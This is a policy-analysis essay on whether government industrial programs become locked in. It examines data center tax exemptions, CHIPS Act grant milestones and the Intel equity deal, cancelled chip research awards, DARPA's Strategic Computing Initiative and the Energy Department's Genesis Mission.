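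Data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters, and a pledge to support a moratorium doesn't guarantee that one will pass. But Ruddock writes that political groups backed by AI investors spent millions and achieved little.

Two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The Data Center Coalition accepted that developers need to earn more trust but warned that places with moratoriums would lose tax revenue. OpenAI's request is not much of a concession until it supports a rule that costs it money, because companies that expect regulation have good reason to help write it.

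### Does the opposition disprove lock-in?

Decisions in Virginia and Ohio disprove the strongest version of the lock-in argument, that states won't act against an industry once it has invested enough money. Virginia's legislators put a large new tax on the data center industry after it had invested more than $80 billion in the state in two years. Ohio suspended its tax exemption for data centers, and its regulators approved an electricity tariff that four of the largest technology companies opposed.

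Existing data centers have kept most of their advantages, because local measures mainly restrict where companies can build next. AEP Ohio's tariff exempts customers who already had service or a contract, although AEP Ohio says that could change in a pending rate case. Virginia would keep losing tax revenue even if it banned new data centers, because replacement servers are also exempt. Companies bought $54.8 billion of exempt equipment in fiscal 2024 and 2025. If they replaced just that equipment every five years at the same price, Virginia would give up about $650 million a year.

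A ban would also change who defends the exemption. Construction workers would have less to gain from it, since most of their jobs come from new projects. Counties such as Loudoun would have more to gain, because they could no longer replace tax revenue from an aging data center with revenue from a new one. Owners of existing data centers might also benefit, since a ban would protect them from local competition. A subsidy can last for years in these conditions. Ohio's coal-plant charges continued for about five years after a bribery scandal discredited the law behind them.

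States have sound reasons to treat existing projects more gently than proposed ones. A company that invested because of a written promise has a better claim than one still choosing a site, and a state that breaks its agreements may have to offer more to attract later projects. However, Virginia's agreements last a long time, and legislators committed to them without knowing the cost.

Virginia can end the exemption for most companies without breaking a promise by letting it expire in 2035. Until then, it continues unless legislators act. Data center companies plan 15 to 20 years ahead, so they will want to know well before 2035 whether legislators will renew it. Amazon may not need to know, because the 2023 law could let it keep the exemption until 2050.

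## CHIPS Act awards and the Intel amendment

Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax for years after they meet a few early targets. The federal government attached stricter conditions to its grants for chip plants under the CHIPS Act of 2022. A company gets each payment only after it has built or installed what it promised, and may have to return the money if the whole project finishes too late. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department, which runs the program, waived most of these conditions for Intel, the winner of the largest grant, in exchange for about a tenth of the company. That month it also canceled the main contract in the act's research program.

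### A law about shortages

A chip shortage from 2020 to 2023 hurt carmakers, medical equipment companies and others. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) describes a longer decline behind the shortage, in which the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. By then, about three-quarters of chips came from Asia. American plants made no leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced processors, in commercial quantities.

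Congress authorized chip subsidies in a defense law for fiscal 2021 and funded them in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. It provided $39 billion for chip plants and $11 billion for research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), legislators in 2021 worried about losing industrial ground to China, depending on imports during a pandemic, and having too little domestic production for national security. The case for the subsidies therefore included competition with China from the start, but it didn't depend on AI or on a deadline.

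AI became more important when Commerce chose the projects. Nearly 40% of the first 40 projects will make leading-edge logic chips, and Commerce estimates that they will raise the American share of that market from zero to 20% by 2030. Companies don't expect to reach their last milestones until October 2033. If the AI race is over by 2028, most of these plants would probably help little, but they would still make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and South Korea for chips.

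### How an award pays out

Commerce signs preliminary terms with an applicant, then examines its plans and finances before signing a binding contract. By July 2025 it had received 103 applications and made awards to 19 companies. The awards covered between 4.6% and 38.8% of a project's expected capital cost, with a median of 14.2%.

This is milestone-gated funding, meaning that Commerce releases the money in parts, each after the company has shown a stated result. A milestone might be a finished building, installed equipment or a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains the three kinds of dates in the contracts:

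| Date | Applies to | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated completion date | A milestone or the whole project | No payment is lost |
| Due date, or "longstop" date | A milestone | The company loses the payment for that milestone |
| Clawback date | The whole project | Commerce may demand back money it has already paid |

Suppose a milestone is worth $200 million, with an anticipated date of March 2027 and a due date of March 2028. A company that finishes in September 2027 is six months late but still gets the $200 million. If it finishes in April 2028, it gets nothing for that milestone, though it keeps its earlier payments if the whole project is complete by the clawback date.

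Commerce also negotiated profit-sharing agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects. These require a company to pay the government part of any profits above a set threshold. Applicants that want large grants have a reason to forecast low profits, because their plants then appear to need more help. Commerce wanted the agreements to encourage honest forecasts and didn't expect to make money from them.

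### Results up to April 2026

By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid $13.1 billion, about 42% of the $31.2 billion it awarded in grants. Eleven companies other than Intel had received payments for completing 24 milestones. They had completed all 24 by their due dates and about half by their anticipated dates. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, and nine of those were past their anticipated dates.

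No unfinished milestone had reached its due date, so Commerce had not yet had to refuse a payment for lateness. The perfect record on due dates partly reflects the slack in the contracts. Some slack makes sense, since a contractor's delay of a few months shouldn't cost a company a payment that its lenders are counting on. But because of that slack, the contracts have not yet faced their hardest test, a missed due date.

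Commerce can also agree to change the dates. It did so with one company, changing all three kinds of dates for two projects, which are now due to finish two years later than planned. In return, the company added a project elsewhere that it could start operating sooner. That may have been a good bargain for both sides, but it shows that Commerce decides how firm a clawback date is.

The $13.1 billion total also overstates progress. Intel received $7.865 billion of it, including about $5.7 billion for which it no longer had to meet any milestones. All other companies together had received about $5.2 billion.

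### Intel's original terms

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), signed that November, divided the $7.865 billion among sites in four states, with $65 million set aside for training workers. Arizona would get $3.94 billion, Oregon $1.86 billion, Ohio $1.5 billion and New Mexico $500 million. Intel could request a payment only after completing a milestone and before its due date. No payment could exceed what Intel had spent on eligible costs.

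Two of the plants, the one in Ohio and Fab 62 in Arizona, also had "customer milestones", which presumably required Intel to find buyers for the chips. Intel could complete either project without meeting these milestones, but it would not receive the money attached to them. This was a sensible precaution, because a company paid only for construction might build a plant that nobody needs.

The clawback was fairly lenient. If Intel missed the clawback date for a plant, Commerce could demand up to the full amount it had paid for that plant. In setting the amount, it could consider how close the plant was to completion and whether a slump in the chip market had caused the delay. If Intel was likely to finish within a year of the clawback date, Commerce could recover no more than 20%. The abandonment rule was stricter and let Commerce reclaim everything it had paid for a project if all work at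 the site stopped for 180 consecutive days.

### What changed in August 2025

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the act and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. Congress kept the act, and his administration set out to negotiate better terms. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that grants of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Only two of the 40 projects had grants of 5% or less. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American memory-chip maker Micron got below 4% by promising to invest more of their own money, and Micron received another $275 million.

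Intel was in a weaker position. In February it postponed the opening of its Ohio plant to 2030 or 2031, and in July it said it might cancel the plant if it couldn't find more customers. On August 22 it agreed to give the government up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in return for $8.87 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that all the money came from awards Intel had already won. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of its CHIPS grant, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to supply secure chips to the military and intelligence agencies.

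Five days later, Intel and Commerce rewrote the grant agreement. The text is attached to a second Intel *Form 8-K* (2025):

| Term | November 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining $5.7 billion | Paid as Intel met milestones | Paid at once |
| When a project is complete | When Intel has met the required milestones | When Intel has spent $7.865 billion on all projects combined |
| Start of eligible spending | February 2024 | February 2023 |
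| Money for each site | Fixed | Movable, up to $3 billion per project |
| Profit sharing | Up to 75% of the money paid for a project | None |
| Repayment if Intel abandons a site | Yes | No |

Intel certified that it had already spent the $7.865 billion, so Commerce treated all six projects as complete. One of them, the Ohio plant, was still at least five years from opening. Its basement level had been finished in late 2024, according to Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025). The contract still includes a clawback for late completion, but it can't apply to a project that Commerce already treats as complete. Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones that Commerce removed.

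Some conditions still apply. Intel can't use the grant for dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities. If it breaks these rules, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

The Secure Enclave money also kept its original conditions. Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, and one is released to the government for every $20 it pays. If some of the money is still unpaid when the program ends, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. If P is the share price, the government gains P − 20 on each escrowed share by paying and P/2 by not paying, so below $40 it would gain more financially by not paying. It probably wouldn't withhold the money while the military needs the chips, but Intel bears the risk of nonpayment.

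### A penalty for selling the factories

Intel designs its own chips and also runs a foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The government wanted Intel to keep its factories, so the government received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant, which expires in August 2030, only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%.

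If Intel sold the foundry business while its shares traded above $20, the government could buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each, and the discount from the market price would come at the other shareholders' expense. At $55 a share, roughly the price in early November 2026, they would lose about $8.4 billion. At $25 they would lose $1.2 billion, and at $20 or less they would lose nothing.

The warrant is therefore weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is when Intel would be most tempted to sell. The warrant could also discourage a sale that would be good for the factories. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce could demand its money back if Intel lost control of a separate foundry company before finishing its projects, unless the buyer had the means to complete them. The warrant has no such exception, although the government could promise a suitable buyer not to exercise it.

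### A good investment with fewer conditions

As an investment, the deal has done well so far:

| Date | Value of the 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|
| August 2025 (price paid) | $8.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026 | About $61 billion |
| July 15, 2026 | $44.6 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | About $24 billion |

The June and November values come from *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Even after the fall in value, the government had a paper gain of about $15 billion, including on the shares still in escrow. Under the original terms, it would have spent the same money on plants and perhaps received a share of their profits. Since late August 2026, the government has been free to sell the shares it holds outright, but only through broad public offerings.

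The price has swung too much for this gain to prove that the deal was wise. Demand for chips has also surged for reasons unrelated to the government's stake, and worldwide sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier. As a shareholder, the government also has a financial reason to keep the AI boom going. Unlike others with an interest in Intel's success, it can set tariffs and export controls.

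The other main argument for the deal is that Intel was too important to lose. It is the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips. TSMC and Samsung are building plants in the United States, but they do most of their research abroad. If Intel had run out of money in 2025, a contract that withheld payment until it finished a building would have helped little. Releasing $5.7 billion at once gave it time. Intel has since recovered so strongly that, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), it ran out of capacity after canceling plants in three countries.

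Commerce could have rescued Intel without giving up every milestone. It could have paid some of the money immediately and kept the rest for later stages, or moved the due dates as it did for another company. The government's shares don't replace the lost conditions, because it has to vote with Intel's board on most matters and so can't use its votes to get the Ohio plant built.

Progress since the amendment has differed by site. In Arizona, Intel is installing production equipment in Fab 62, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. In Ohio, where Intel originally hoped to deliver chips in 2025, workers had installed a major steel truss by October 2026. Intel plans to finish the first factory there in 2030 and the second in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026). Intel calls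 the site critical to its long-term strategy but keeps adjusting the schedule to customer demand, as Vugrincic (2026) reported in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*.

Building at the pace of demand is better than finishing a plant with no customers. The delay to 2030 came before the amendment removed the milestones, so their removal didn't cause it. But if Intel abandoned the Ohio site now, it would owe nothing for doing so and could assign up to the full $1.5 billion meant for Ohio to its other projects.

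The government got a better financial return than a grant would have given it, but less assurance that Intel will build the plants. That would be a reasonable trade if the aim was to keep Intel in business, but it is harder to defend if the aim was a new chip plant in Ohio.

### Whether the deal will stand

Intel warned investors in 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration might decide the transaction was unauthorized and void. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, has since sued Intel's board and the Commerce Department. Court papers suggest that Commerce told Intel the stake was not negotiable, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case on December 10.

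If Commerce did force the deal on Intel, other companies have reason to worry about their own contracts, even though Intel's shareholders have done well. A company that puts up most of the money for a plant wants to know that the government won't ask for a share of the business halfway through. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no manufacturing award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. One other company has given Commerce a warrant to buy its shares. GlobalFoundries, another large recipient, said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it.

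It has become common for companies to give the government equity in return for new awards. USA Rare Earth, which is building mines and magnet factories, gave Commerce shares worth $277 million in return for an award of the same amount, and warrants in return for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements, another magnet maker, and affiliates of the metal refiner Crucible Metals also gave up equity. These companies knew the equity terms before they signed, so the objection to changing a deal afterwards doesn't apply to them.

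But buying shares does less than a grant to change where companies build. Suppose a plant would cost $10 billion in the United States and be worth $9 billion to its owner. A grant of $1.4 billion, which covers about the median share of project costs, makes it worth building. If the government instead pays $1.4 billion for shares worth $1.4 billion, the company has more cash but the plant still loses $1 billion. Buying shares can help a company that can't raise the money for a good project, but it makes up for higher American costs only if the government overpays.

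### The research awards that Commerce canceled

The Commerce Department canceled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion Congress had provided for research. Most of this was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would have shared laboratories and expensive equipment. Natcast had signed up 200 members and awarded $825 million for a facility in New York to study extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the smallest features on chips. It had also chosen a partner in Arizona for a plant where members could test new designs.

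In August 2025, after consulting the Justice Department, Commerce told Natcast it had concluded that the organization's creation violated federal law, and declared the award void. Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for expenses such as leases.

Commerce ended other research awards for different reasons. In December 2025 it canceled a $285 million institute for "digital twins", computer models of chip factories that engineers can use to improve the real ones. It used its right to terminate "for convenience", which doesn't require the recipient to have done anything wrong. Officials told GAO that the institute didn't match the administration's priorities.

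Three awards of $100 million each were for advanced packaging, the techniques for connecting chips to one another. Commerce ended one in April 2026, before paying anything. Another recipient was paid $11.3 million for its early milestones, completed more from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid, and then stopped work. Milestones are supposed to protect the funder if a recipient doesn't deliver, and they gave this recipient little protection against nonpayment. In July 2026 Commerce was still deciding what to do with the two remaining awards.

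### Why research was easier to stop than factories

Natcast had almost nothing that was expensive to abandon. Its $64.1 million in closing costs was less than 1% of its award, and most of the laboratories existed only as plans. In the rule for half-built projects, T (the cost of stopping) was tiny and C (the cost still to pay) was nearly the whole $7.4 billion. A chip plant is different because a company has often spent billions of its own money by the time the first grant payment arrives. Canceling the grant could leave a half-finished building, prompt a lawsuit and anger the governor.

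Natcast also had few powerful defenders. Its 200 members each expected a modest benefit, and none depended on the center to stay in business. Natcast relied on a single award and had no sales or shareholders to support it. New York and Arizona would have gained the most from its laboratories, but most of the jobs didn't exist yet.

Congress had already appropriated the money, so Commerce could cancel the contracts and look for new uses for the funds without another vote. The supersonic transport program, by contrast, ended when Congress refused to keep funding it, even though President Nixon still wanted it.

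None of these reasons concerns whether the research was worth doing, and Commerce is still legally required to establish both the technology center and a packaging program. In April 2026 it published a new charter under which it will run the center itself, but by May it had not begun working with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO estimates that Commerce lost at least two years of planning time by changing its approach. GAO recommended that Commerce write a detailed plan, and Commerce agreed.

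A new administration should be able to end research that it considers badly designed, and ending this research early kept the waste small, though having a replacement ready would have been better. Since September 2025, Commerce has instead invited proposals in several fields, particularly AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. It has awarded $900 million to three companies in exchange for equity, including $500 million to SandboxAQ to use AI to develop new materials for chipmaking. It has also announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. Some of this work may be valuable, but Commerce hasn't explained how it fits the research programs Congress required.

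### Companies that waited for the money

Uncertain funding can also delay the plants it is meant to support. More than two years passed between the signing of the act and the first final award, in September 2024. During that time, several companies changed their plans:

- **Samsung** announced a plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and expected to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it moved full-scale production to 2025. Trade press reports linked the change to the wait for federal money.
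- **TSMC** delayed its second Arizona plant by at least a year in January 2024 and gave uncertainty about its award as one of the reasons.
- **GlobalFoundries** was waiting for Congress to pass the act before it submitted construction plans for a second plant in Malta, New York, according to local news reports from January 2022.

Companies that wanted faster payments had a reason to blame the government for delays, but they also faced other problems. TSMC had delayed its first Arizona plant because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Micron moved the opening of its first New York plant from 2028 to 2030, which the county government attributed to shortages of labor and supplies. Demand can matter more than any of these factors. In December 2025, after its award was settled, TSMC reportedly moved the opening of its second Arizona plant up from 2028 to 2027 because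 customers wanted more AI chips.

The evidence is better that companies respond to subsidies they expect. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, described by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring because they expected federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. That was more than a year before the act became law. If companies act on promises, breaking one could weaken the next one. In mid-July 2026, ten companies with preliminary terms from 2024 or early 2025 were still waiting for a final award.

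### The tax credit deadline

The act's tax credit can be worth more to a company than its grant. The credit originally covered 25% of eligible investment in chip plants and chipmaking equipment factories, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. For a $10 billion plant whose costs all qualified, the credit would be $3.5 billion, compared with about $1.4 billion from a grant of the median size. A company can get the credit without winning a competition or negotiating milestones with Commerce.

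But construction has to begin by the end of 2026. Congress had not extended the deadline as of mid-July, when the Congressional Research Service listed an extension among Congress's options. A company that could start our $10 billion plant in either December or January would lose $3.5 billion by waiting, even if it would learn much more about demand in another few months. The deadline encourages companies to start plants before they are sure they need them. Plants that qualify don't have to be built quickly, and the Treasury will still be paying for them long after the deadline.

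## The Genesis Mission and the Strategic Computing Initiative

The Commerce Department could cancel its main chip research contract cheaply because hardly any of the laboratories existed yet. The Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, during an AI race with Japan. About four years later, a new manager turned the program away from AI, and little of it proved hard to stop. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, relies on a similar argument about China. It has many more partners, and its director wants Congress to write it into law.

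### An AI race with Japan

In October 1981 Japan announced a national project to develop new kinds of computers for the 1990s (Warren 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). These "Fifth Generation" machines would reason with stored knowledge as well as calculate. Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in cars and consumer electronics, so many Americans took the project as seriously as they had taken Sputnik.

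Two years later, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its answer. *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". Japan helped sell the program, but DARPA also had a military case for it. The executive summary, which doesn't mention Japan, argues that existing computers could not cope with surprises in battle, and that recent advances in AI, computer design and chips could solve the problem if one program combined them.

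The plan had three applications:

- an autonomous land vehicle, for the Army
- a "pilot's associate" to help fighter pilots, for the Air Force
- a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups, for the Navy

DARPA was building military support for the program from the start, so it wanted a mix of applications that involved all three services. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the officials who chose the applications looked for ones that the research could plausibly support and that would interest the military.

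The budget was more cautious. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, together about half of the total. It left the next two years blank, with a note that funding would depend on "program progress".

### What the program missed

Each application had a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations. The vehicle was supposed to follow a road at 10 km/h in 1985, avoid obstacles at 20 km/h in 1986 and cross open country at 5 km/h in 1987. That year researchers got it across about 600 meters of rough ground at roughly 3 km/h, which was impressive for the time but of no use to an army. The demonstrations also took up effort that could have gone into research. The standard history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), has a section called "The Tyranny of the Demonstration" in its chapter on the vehicle.

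Neither the vehicle nor the pilot's associate went into service. DARPA gave up on combining vision, language and planning in one machine and went back to working on them separately. Military planning software did better. In 1991 the armed forces began using a program called DART to schedule transport. By one estimate, it had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. That estimate is hard to check, and DART was not one of the three applications in the 1983 plan.

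Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987 and cut AI funding heavily. He thought the agency should "surf" rather than "dog paddle", and that AI was not "the next wave", according to the encyclopedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*. More of the money went to computers that run many calculations in parallel. In the early 1990s what remained of the program merged into a wider federal effort on high-performance computing, and by 1993 it had disappeared as a separate program, after costing about $1 billion.

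The Japanese project ended at about the same time, after spending roughly $400 million. Its engineers built working parallel computers, but few companies wanted them because ordinary machines had improved so quickly. The government offered the software to anyone for free.

The race argument had therefore proved wrong, at least about this rival. But Schwartz made the cuts several years before the Japanese project ended, because the American research was disappointing. DARPA could judge its own results, such as the slow vehicle, without deciding whether Japan was a threat.

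### Why so little stayed locked in

Most of the Strategic Computing Initiative's money paid for people and research contracts, which have a high salvage value. A computer scientist can move from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, to parallel computers much more easily than a builder can convert a canal to another use. Some shared resources also stayed useful after the program ended, including a DARPA service that made small batches of chips for university designers.

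The people in charge also kept changing. Roland and Shiman list seven directors of DARPA during the program, including one acting director. The computing office had five heads, one of them acting, before DARPA split it in two in 1991. Schwartz had not chosen the three applications, and his reputation did not depend on continuing them. Because DARPA ran the program from its own budget, he could also redirect the money without asking Congress to close anything.

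Many of the universities and computer makers that had supported Strategic Computing moved on to high-performance computing, whose supporters could point to Japanese supercomputers as the new threat. The federal government kept funding advanced computing, but for a different purpose. This is a mild form of lock-in, and a fairly healthy one if the new purpose is better. Linda Cohen counts a research program as a failure if the government doesn't change it after bad news, and Strategic Computing did well by that standard.

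Its flexibility hurt researchers whose work needed more time, because managers who could quickly drop failing projects could also drop slow ones that would have succeeded. Schwartz's doubts about expert systems look reasonable now, since later AI took a different route. But driverless vehicles did eventually work, after DARPA had to revive interest in them with prize races in 2004 and 2005.

Even veterans of the Strategic Computing Initiative disagreed afterwards about its goals and achievements. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the program, then withdrew its support under a new office director, who feared that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavorable one against the agency.

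### What the Genesis order requires

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The comparison conveys urgency, but the Manhattan Project had one product and a clear test of success, while the Genesis Mission covers at least 20 scientific challenges, from fusion power to critical minerals. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. To help do this, the Energy Department is building a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental facilities with AI models.

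The order set a tight schedule:

| Days after the order | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 | List at least 20 national challenges |
| 90 | Identify the federal computing resources available |
| 120 | Choose initial data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | Review the national laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 | Try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |

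Each year, the energy secretary must also update the list of challenges and report to the president on the platform, its users and the research results. These are useful checks on whether officials are building what they promised. But the order doesn't specify what result would justify ending the mission, or what size would be too large for what it achieves.

### How to tell whether science has doubled

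Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, but whether that growth reflects better research depends on how productivity is measured. If it means papers per dollar, AI can raise it by making papers cheaper to write, whether or not they contain anything new. Cutting the budget can raise it too. The administration has asked Congress to reduce the department's Office of Science from $8.24 billion to $7.14 billion in fiscal 2027. Papers published that year will mostly come from earlier grants, so output might hardly change at first. If output stayed the same, measured productivity would rise by about 15% without any improvement in research.

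The department could avoid this by choosing specific measures in advance, such as the time needed to find and test a new alloy, and recording how long it takes now. It would also need a comparison group, because scientists everywhere are adopting AI and research could speed up a great deal even without the Genesis Mission.

The applications offer a good way to make that comparison. More than 5,000 teams applied for the first awards, and the department chose 278, or about one in 18. Evaluators could follow the teams that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost, which were probably of similar quality, and see which achieved more. They could also start before the people involved have reputations to defend, which the historians of Strategic Computing could not do. The White House has told science agencies to study which kinds of funding work best, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026),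 a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

### The $5 billion and the company credits

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, as reported in E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. The parts that AIP itemized add up to much less:

| Source | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
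|---|---|---|
| Energy Department research awards | Over $250 million | Teams selected, terms still under negotiation |
| Defense Department, fiscal 2026 | Over $200 million | "On track" |
| Defense Department, fiscal 2027 | Over $1.3 billion | Planned for a budget year that had not begun |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Estimate for the next few years |

That is about $1.85 billion, 70% of which was planned spending for the following year. Some of the rest may be existing research under a new name, which would make the mission look larger than it is and make it easier to shrink.

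The Energy Department had already announced $320 million for AI in science in December 2025, largely for its own laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. Part of the money came from the 2025 tax law instead of regular appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

By October, 11 companies had also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. The companies are probably counting these at list prices, in which case providing them will cost less than $2.4 billion. Scientists can still do a lot with free computing, but a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's products will find it expensive to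 switch, and somebody will have to pay for the computing when the credits run out.

### Small awards and large ones

Under the department's call for proposals, Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply for either in 2026. Phase I teams don't move up automatically but can compete for a Phase II award later. The department can therefore try many ideas cheaply and end its support for most of them by not choosing them for Phase II.

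The timing weakens this arrangement. Phase I teams must apply for Phase II by December 17, 2026, according to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*, a university summary of the call. The department announced the first 278 projects on July 22, so those teams had less than five months, including the time spent negotiating their awards. It announced 18 more on October 8, and the six of those in Phase I had ten weeks. Reviewers will have to judge many nine-month projects before the work is finished, based on early results and the strength of the new proposal.

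The October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), put the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than the sum of the counts in the two announcements. Its 12 new Phase II awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each on average. The largest award, for using AI to build and run nuclear plants, is $60 million over three years, well above the range in the call.

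### A constituency in the making

The mission already has supporters in many places. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. In all, 342 institutions are taking part, including 157 companies. The department required large teams to include an industry partner, so the competition's rules account for part of this coalition. The mission's consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November. In October the department added $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026), so some scientists will start their careers on Genesis money.

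The projects' geographical reach is less certain. The July announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), refers to a response "spanning all 50 states", which seems to describe the applications and doesn't establish that every state has a winning project. Members of Congress had something definite to lose with Clinch River because of its subcontractors, but they would have very little to lose with Genesis if their state's applications were rejected.

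Japan's computers had alarmed DARPA, but in June 2026 the Energy Department agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Axios that for the work to survive political changes, Congress needed to provide more money for science and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission.

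### Whether other research is paying for it

A constituency can also grow at the expense of other scientists. Almeida (2026) wrote in April that nuclear physics programs at the national laboratories faced cuts of roughly a third in fiscal 2026 because officials were moving money to the Genesis Mission, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady. This claim deserves some caution. It appeared on the blog of Granted AI, which sells tools to grant applicants, and Almeida gives the administration's proposed cut to the Office of Science as 7%, whereas Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, gives it as 14%.

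The Office of Science and five other offices of the department jointly issued its $293 million call for proposals. Another post on the blog, *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, oversimplifies in arguing that the call drew on the existing Office of Science budget. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

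These accounts depend partly on what counts as diversion. If a budget stays flat and a new program takes some of it, older programs get less, even if nobody formally transfers their money. The effect on a nuclear physicist who loses a grant is the same either way. The best evidence would be each research division's spending before and after the mission began, which the department could publish.

The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the Office of Science by 13% while making AI, and the Genesis Mission in particular, a main priority. It would take another $1.2 billion from unspent hydrogen funds for a new AI and quantum office, mostly to support three supercomputers. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden White House, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission should be part of a larger research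 portfolio, not a replacement for the rest of it.

Scientists who fear for their budgets still support AI. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office of Science, wants $9.5 billion for it in 2027, according to AAU's *FY27 Energy Science Coalition Appropriation Recommendation*. The coalition lists AI among the most urgent needs and also cites competition with China. The race argument can thus support the older research programs as well as the AI program that may be taking money from them.

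### The case without a race

Gil has stressed urgency, saying that time is the one thing "we don't have a luxury on". But in *Darío Gil*, an interview with Nuwer (2026) for Scientific American, he also made a case that does not depend on competing with a rival. He compared AI and quantum computers to telescopes and microscopes, as new instruments for studying things too complex for older methods.

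Many of the projects fit that description. A team at the University of California San Diego plans to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size, and one led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate a fusion device. These projects would be worth doing even if transformative AI were 25 years away and China had no AI program.

If AI can do most AI research by 2028, the mission's software for helping today's models run experiments may be obsolete before a three-year award ends. Well-organized data and robotic laboratories should keep their value, because better AI could use them too. Gil says that preparing old datasets for AI still takes a huge amount of work. That work is probably the safest place to spend the money if officials don't know how quickly AI will advance.

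### What Congress has agreed to pay

Congress has so far supported the mission cautiously. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion in 2027, $125 million above the 2026 program level, with more money for AI, according to the committee's *FY27 Energy and Water Bill Summary*. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) noted in June that the committee supports the mission but wants more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs. The Senate committee's November draft would cap Genesis work in three Energy Department offices at about $467.8 million.

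Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request for the AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gil told Wilkinson that the Genesis Mission was "limited by funding" and called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

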